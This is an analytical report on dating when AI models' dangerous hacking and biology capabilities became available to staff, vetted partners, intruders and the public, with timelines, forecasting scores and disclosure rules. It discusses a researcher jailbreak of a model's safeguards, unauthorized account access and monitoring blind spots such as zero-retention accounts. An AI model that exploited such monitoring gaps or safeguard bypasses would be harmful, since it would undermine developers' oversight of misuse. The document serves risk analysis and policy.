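How quickly a developer notices an intruder depends on what data it can review. Anthropic requires data retention for its cyber program so it can monitor for misuse. With a month of stored requests, its staff can recognize a harmful project even if each request looks innocent. But if they start looking 60 days into a compromise, the first half of the record may already be gone, and they may never learn the day the compromise began.

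Some organizations have an exemption called zero data retention, often because their requests contain confidential information. Automated filters can in principle still stop a request as it arrives, but staff cannot review earlier requests, so they are much less likely to notice a slow project or a change in how someone uses an account. Anthropic plans to introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. Until that is in place, every customer in the cyber program on Amazon Bedrock has a retention exemption.

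Third-party platforms put another company between the developer and the user. Qian describes the extreme case of an unauthorized reseller: the developer sees only the reseller's address, and a harmful project may be spread over several accounts. Approved platforms are much better because their customers have to enroll with Anthropic directly. But the platform still runs the software people use, and it may be the only party that can tell whether an account has one user or several.

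These blind spots can change the estimate a lot, even if the average stays the same. Suppose 90% of compromises last 7 days on average, but the other 10% affect accounts the developer can barely see and last 77 days on average. The overall average is still 14 days, but the number lasting at least 60 days rises from 0.7 to 2.3 a year, and nearly all of those are on the hard-to-see accounts. An analyst should therefore ask how many users have retention exemptions or go through other platforms, and estimate cutoff times for those users separately.

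### When a compromise should move the date

A compromise should move the actor-reach date only if there is good evidence for each of the following:

- The intruder reached a configuration with the threshold capability, not a weaker model or a fallback.
- The intruder fits the threat model.
- The access lasted at least d days, counting any replacement accounts.

If all three hold, the actor-reach date becomes the first day of the intruder's access, even if the developer discovers it months later. If there is good evidence of capability and duration but not of who the intruder was, the recorded date should stay the same, and the earliest possible date should move back to the first day of access. Otherwise the compromise should only be noted. Good evidence could be a statement from the developer, a court case or documents that reporters have checked, but one unnamed source is not enough.

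CB-1 requires many intruders, so a single stolen account should never move the date, but a market that sold working access to strangers could. If anyone could buy that access, the analyst should also treat the first day of open sales as the date of an unannounced general release.

Stolen accounts don't change the trusted-release date, because the developer has not admitted anyone new. They can reveal an earlier existence date, since if a group was using an unreleased model on a certain day, the model existed by then.

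The table applies the rule to the reported cases, for a threat model in which an attacker needs Mythos-level hacking help for one day.

| Case | Capability | Intruder | Duration | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum group, from April 7 | Mythos Preview; safeguards unknown | No evidence of harmful intent | At least 14 days | Keep the recorded date; make April 7 the earliest possible one |
| Alleged China-linked group, by June | Mythos or a jailbroken Fable 5 | Would probably fit | Unknown | Note it; move the date if the government or Anthropic confirms it |
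| Stolen key used against other companies | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Criminals | About three weeks | Note it |
| Attempts to reach a pre-release Claude | None reached | Criminals | None | Note it |

For an attacker who needs 60 days, April 7 remains the earliest possible date only if the April group kept its access until June 6.

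## Following the configurations over time and writing the date down

A developer can move a crossing date without training a new model by loosening a classifier, admitting another group of users or withdrawing a product. Each of these changes who can use an existing ability. Anthropic did all of them with its Mythos-class models in 2026, so a record with one date per model name would have been wrong for much of the year.

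| Date in 2026 | What changed | New weights? |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | Yes |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces that about 50 partners have Mythos Preview for defensive security work | A later snapshot |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations become eligible | No |
| June 9 | Everyone gets Fable 5; the partners get Mythos 5 | Yes |
| June 12 | A US export-control order leads Anthropic to turn off both models | No |
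| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations | No |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | No |
| August 7 | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology blocks | No |
| August 21 | Enterprise customers can run scans on Mythos 5 through Claude Security | No |
| By August 27 | The first life scientists enroll for Mythos without the biology blocks | No |
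| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 replace version 5, and Fable may now look for software flaws | Yes |
| October 6 | Security teams can apply for Mythos through three cyber tiers | No |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 replace version 5.1 | Yes |

Eight of the thirteen changes involved no new weights. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's announcements, and press reports agree with them where the two overlap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, covered the April preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had publicly confirmed the end of the June restrictions. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, described the same split in November between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos.

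### The June suspension

Anthropic received the export-control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for every customer.

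The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. All eight produced the same demonstration. If Anthropic's test was fair, the bypass gave nobody Mythos-level hacking ability, and June 12 is not evidence that the danger threshold was crossed. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check it.

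The existence date did not change, because Anthropic kept the weights. The other dates are harder to handle because Fable 5's first public release lasted about three days and the model returned 19 days after the shutdown. An attacker who needed a week of help could not have got it in June, even if the classifiers had failed completely.

Mythos 5 returned sooner, but only for some US organizations. On September 1 Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organizations, so partners elsewhere had probably gone 81 days without a current Mythos model. Some may have kept Mythos Preview, because the order named only the two newer models and Anthropic said its others were unaffected. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Trusted access to the hacking ability therefore probably continued during the lapse in trusted access to Mythos 5.

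The Fable 5 that returned on July 1 was a different configuration from the one Anthropic withdrew. Its new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and interrupted ordinary coding work more often. An inventory should therefore have two entries for Fable 5, with an opening date for each and a closing date for the first.

### Which changes to the blocks matter

The August change let the public ask more questions, but it did not give them CB-1 help (help with known chemical or biological weapons). Anthropic sorts requests into clearly benign, dual-use and clearly harmful ones, plus a safety margin of very likely benign requests that it blocks as a precaution. On August 7 it moved the boundary within the safety margin to allow questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. It still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

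A change inside the safety margin does not affect any crossing date, but a change that lets the public ask dual-use questions may be a general release. The September change to Fable's cybersecurity blocks let the public ask such questions. In June, Anthropic had classed searching for software flaws as one of the ambiguous requests that its classifiers block, but from September 1 anyone could use Fable 5.1 for this.

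Anthropic also changed the model that answers biology requests flagged by Fable 5, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August. A user who asked a blocked virology question in both months got an answer from a stronger model the second time, although Fable itself had not changed. The record therefore needs a separate entry for the fallback model.

### Dating the hacking ability

The threshold here is the ability to "autonomously discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems ...", which Anthropic attributed to Mythos Preview in the model's system card. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic's scaling policy sets no threshold for hacking, so an analyst has to borrow a description like this one. According to a footnote in the card, the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model from the public.

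| Date | Best estimate | Possible range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | February 24, 2026 | Shortly before February 24 to April 7 | Internal use began on February 24; Anthropic described the ability on April 7 |
| Trusted release | April 7, 2026 | February 24 to April 7 | Partners had access by the time of the announcement |
| Actor reach, for a one-day project | No confirmed case | April 7 or later | A forum group got in on April 7, with no evidence of harmful intent |
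| General release | Not by December 5, 2026 | After December 5 | Fable still reroutes requests to write exploits |

The weights existed by February 23 at the latest, because Anthropic reviewed the early version for 24 hours before opening it to staff on February 24. Anthropic does not specify whether that version or a later one first found and exploited unknown flaws. The public could not have recorded the date at the time, because the most capable model in Anthropic's February risk report was Opus 4.6 and Anthropic published the February 24 date six weeks later.

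*Trusted release.* Some of Anthropic's first partners may have started before April 7, since Anthropic wrote in June that it had announced in early April that they "had access". Government bodies and other outside groups tested the model before release, but they count as the developer's testers.

*Actor reach.* The earliest possible date is April 7, based on the forum group described in the section on stolen accounts. There is no latest date, because no investigator has confirmed that a malicious user got in.

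The general-release date depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. If the threshold covers only finding flaws, the date is September 1, the day Fable 5.1 became available. If the model must also write the exploit, there is no general-release date yet.

The gap between existence and trusted release is 42 days. The gap between existence and general release is at least 284 days and grows by one every day that Fable's classifiers hold. For the threshold that covers only finding flaws, the gap between existence and general release is 189 days.

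### Dating CB-1

CB-1 is harder to date because Anthropic was slow to say whether its models had the capability. In April it wrote that it was "hard to be confident" about Mythos Preview. On August 7 it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in developing a biological weapon, and on September 1 it judged in a summary that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. The estimates below assume that Mythos Preview had them too.

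| Date | Best estimate | Possible range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | February 24, 2026 | May 2025 or earlier, to mid-August 2026 | Anthropic could not rule out the ability in Opus 4; Mythos 5.1 existed by mid-August |
| Trusted release | August 2026 | April 7 to August 27 | The first life scientists had enrolled by August 27 |
| Actor reach, by a large number of people | No known case | Unknown | No public report of such access |
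| General release | Not by December 5, 2026 | After December 5 | Fable still sends virology and toxicology questions to Opus |

Anthropic's documents narrow the trusted-release date more than its program announcements do. The Glasswing announcement left open whether the April partners had the model without its biology blocks. The system card largely rules this out. Anthropic applied its real-time classifiers for CB-1 to Mythos Preview, controlled who could get exemptions from them, and restricted the partners to cybersecurity work. When the partners moved to Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic lifted only the cyber safeguards for them.

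April 7 stays in the table as the earliest possible date because Anthropic might have granted a partner an exemption and because the April classifiers may have been too narrow. Anthropic wrote in June that it was "no longer certain" its narrow blocks were enough. A partner that ignored the terms of use could probably have asked Mythos Preview many ordinary virology questions.

The August 7 post makes it unlikely that trusted access for biologists began before that day. In it, Anthropic wrote that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research and that the company was committed to closing that gap through trusted access. Anthropic would probably have mentioned a program that was already running. If no program was running, the first vetted biologist got access between August 7 and August 27, a window of 20 days. Without that inference, the window starts at the June 9 launch and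 lasts 79 days.

Biologists waited 164 to 184 days between a model's existence and its trusted release for CB-1, about four times as long as the 42 days security teams waited for hacking. General release is again at least 284 days after existence.

All of this applies to the Mythos family, but a question about any Anthropic model has to go back to Opus 4, which the company released on May 22, 2025 with protections meant for models past the threshold that preceded CB-1. If Opus 4 had the ability, the gap between existence and general release is at least 562 days. The trusted-release date could then also fall in 2025, because Anthropic was exempting some vetted organizations from Opus 4's biology classifier.

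### What the gap does to a forecast's score

Suppose that in early 2026 a forecasting site had posted the question "Will Mythos-level hacking ability be available by May 31?" Only the partners had the model on that day, so the resolver, who decides the outcome, could have defended either answer.

Forecasting sites commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better.

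| Forecast | Score if trusted release counts (yes) | Score if only general release counts (no) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The choice of date changes the first forecaster's score sixteenfold and reverses the two forecasters' ranking. This can happen even if both are right about the technology.

Forecasts of a date have the same problem. A prediction of June 1, 2026 is 97 days too late for the existence date and 55 days too late for the trusted-release date, but already at least 187 days too early for the general-release date. Depending on which date they used, researchers measuring the forecaster's skill would conclude that the forecaster expected progress to be slower or faster than it was.

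Vague wording also worsens the scores of people who know the facts. If a resolver will choose the "yes" reading with probability q, a perfectly informed forecaster's best answer is q, which gives an expected score of q × (1 − q). When both readings are equally likely, that score is 0.25, the same as answering 50% to everything. With clear wording, the informed forecaster would score 0.

### A biorisk forecast without a configuration

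The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, published *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* in 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

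The experts were then asked to assume that AI models could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Their median estimate rose to 1.5%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Because the last estimate assumes both protections, it does not show how much the AI safeguards alone contributed.

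Most of the experts expected models to reach that test level only after 2030. Tests by SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that helped create the benchmark, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The forecast was several years off even though the threshold was measurable, so unclear wording cannot explain every mistake in this field.

The assumption specified a test score but not the configuration that produced it. A helpful-only version that reached the score inside a company would hardly change the risk of an epidemic, while a downloadable model that reached it could change the risk a lot. One expert may have pictured the first situation and another the second when estimating the risk under the same assumption. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could therefore reflect both disagreement about biology and disagreement about who has the model.

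The safeguarded scenario left out trusted access. No other scenario had the public version refusing while a vetted biologist's version does not, which is the arrangement Anthropic has used since August 2026. The safeguards and screening together removed 1.1 percentage points of risk. If vetted access restored a tenth of that risk, the estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 0.5%, and if it restored half, to nearly 1%. These shares are hypothetical, and the study gives no basis for choosing between them.

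### When a tier date stops mattering

The date of a restricted release matters as long as the restricted program is the easiest way to get the ability. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, an attacker has no reason to fool a reviewer or steal an account, because refusals are easy to remove from downloaded weights. Another company's public release has this effect only if it lacks effective safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refuses to write exploits for the public, so the Mythos tiers still mattered after its release.

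How long this takes depends on how far open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using a combined index of general benchmarks. Both estimates predate the first Mythos model. They may also be a poor guide to hacking or virology, since a developer that trains its models mainly on coding and mathematics could catch up quickly on general benchmarks but slowly on laboratory work.

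On June 2, Anthropic forecast that rivals would reach Mythos class in 6 to 12 months, between December 2, 2026 and June 2, 2027. It added that rivals could release such models without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's test of the Amazon report is weaker evidence of how far rivals lag. Moonshot has published the weights of its main Kimi models, and Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the one exploit in the report. But a small, older Claude model could do the same, so the task was too easy to show how close Kimi was to Mythos.

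The next table takes Mythos Preview as the first model past CB-1 and applies three possible lags to the day Anthropic announced it.

| Assumed lag | Open-weight equal arrives | Time for which vetting biologists matters, from August 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | July 7, 2026 | None |
| 6 months | October 7, 2026 | 41 days |
| 12 months | April 7, 2027 | 223 days |

If the shortest lag is correct, an amateur could have downloaded the ability seven weeks before the first vetted scientist was known to have it, and no vetting rule would have made a difference to CB-1. Deciding between the rows requires testing the best open-weight model, with its refusals removed, on the same virology and hacking tasks, because general leaderboards are a poor substitute.

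Once an open-weight model passes a fixed threshold such as CB-1, that threshold stays crossed. This doesn't settle the matter for a threshold that only the newest models reach, because an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview may still be far less capable than Mythos 5.2.

Even after an open-weight model catches up, the old dates remain useful for scoring past forecasts and for checking whether a developer kept its promises. They no longer help estimate current risk.

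### A template for a forecast question

"Will AI cross the novel-bioweapons threshold by the end of 2027?" is a typical vague question. The table breaks it into the seven things a resolver needs to know.

| Field | What to specify | Entry for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The harm, and whether it involves known or novel weapons | Novel chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm |
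| Threshold | A published definition and the date of its wording | CB-2 as Anthropic worded it on May 26, 2026, or OpenAI's Critical level in biology as of April 2025 |
| Configuration | Which safeguards are off, and whether specialized models count | Any model whose biology safeguards the developer has reduced for the user; specialized models count, helpful-only test versions do not |
| Eligible users | Who must have access, and in which countries | At least one organization outside the developer, in any country; testers and contractors who rate answers do not count |
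| Minimum duration | How long access must last, and whether interruptions reset the count | 30 days in total; interruptions do not reset the count |
| Accepted evidence | Whose statement settles the question, and by when | A written statement by the developer or a government testing body, published by March 31, 2028 |
| Deadline | The last day for the event, separate from the last day for evidence | December 31, 2027 |

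The rewritten question reads: "By December 31, 2027, will at least one organization outside an AI developer and its testers have used, for at least 30 days in total, a model that meets CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level in biology, with the biology safeguards reduced for that organization? Both definitions are as worded on the dates given above. The question resolves yes only if the developer or a government testing body states in writing, by March 31, 2028, that the model meets one of these definitions."

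A few of these entries settle disputes that the Mythos timeline shows are likely. The date of the wording matters because Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. In April it had conceded that, on a very literal reading of the old text, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave the relevant people "significant help". A question that cited "CB-2" without a date could have resolved yes on that reading.

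The 30 days are counted in total, not in a row, so a suspension like June's does not reset the count. A partner that used Mythos 5 from June 9 to June 12 and again from June 26 had about three days before the order, and the count would continue from there. Access also has to begin by December 2, 2027, because a program that opens later cannot accumulate 30 days before the deadline.

The three extra months for evidence are needed because statements lag behind the events they describe. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before announcing it, and the first unqualified judgment about CB-1 came much later than the announcement.

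The entry on evidence is the most debatable. Developers often write that they "cannot rule out" a capability, and the version above does not count such a statement. The question may therefore resolve no even if the capability exists, especially since Anthropic has said that it may discuss a threshold in less detail once the protections for it are in place. Forecasters can post a second question that counts "cannot rule out" and compare the two answers. A third version, which requires that anyone who signs up has access, would show how long people expect vetting to keep the capability from the public.

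A question about general release also needs a rule for jailbreaks. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily people can find it. A sensible rule would count a jailbroken public version as a general release if the jailbreak scores high on all four and keeps working for the minimum duration. The technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first, because weaker models did the same work.

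### What outsiders cannot see

Some of the information needed to set these dates exists only in the developers' records. Anthropic published approximate numbers of Glasswing partners, but the rules of its Cyber Verification Program include no enrollment figures. The rules allow Anthropic to narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion, with no provision for telling the public how often it does so. Outsiders also don't learn how many applicants it rejected, when the first approved user in each tier started work, or how many organizations have exemptions from a classifier.

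Some of this may also become harder for the developer to see. Under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers will by default do any human review themselves. Anthropic's automated checks will still run, but its staff will not normally read the conversations. If a customer had a malicious employee, the customer would decide whether that employee's requests looked suspicious.

The existing rules require disclosure mainly when a model launches or when something has gone badly wrong.

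| Rule | What developers must disclose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model; critical safety incidents, to a state office, usually within 15 days | Enrollment, removals and most account theft |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents, to the state, within 72 hours | Enrollment and removals |
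| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | A risk report to the EU's AI Office when a model enters the market; serious incidents, within days | Most details stay confidential |

SB 53 is the most useful of these for dating a trusted release. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, excluding access mainly for development or evaluation. A release to 50 vetted partners therefore counts as deployment, and the developer's report must give the release date, the intended uses and the general restrictions on use. Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview on April 7, though only partners could use the model. The law is less clear about changes like those in August and October, where the weights stay the same and only the safeguards or the permitted users change.

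Under SB 53, unauthorized access counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves the model's weights and leads to death or injury. The forum group that used Mythos Preview for two weeks never had the weights, and nobody reported an injury, so Anthropic probably had no duty under that provision to tell California about the largest known leak of a restricted model. Reports to the state are confidential, and the public gets only an anonymized summary once a year, starting in 2027.

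European regulators get more information. Companies that follow the EU code have to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within about five days, and they must update their risk report if they have reason to think its safety argument no longer holds. Greatly loosening a trusted-access program could meet that condition, in which case the AI Office would know about the change but an outside analyst would not.

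None of these rules would produce an enrollment count. For each tier, a developer could publish the date of first use and quarterly counts of the organizations and people admitted, rejected and removed, without naming any customer. The date of first use would narrow the 20-day window for vetted biologists to a single day. The quarterly counts would give N, the size of the program in the earlier vetting estimate, which analysts now have to guess to within a factor of ten.
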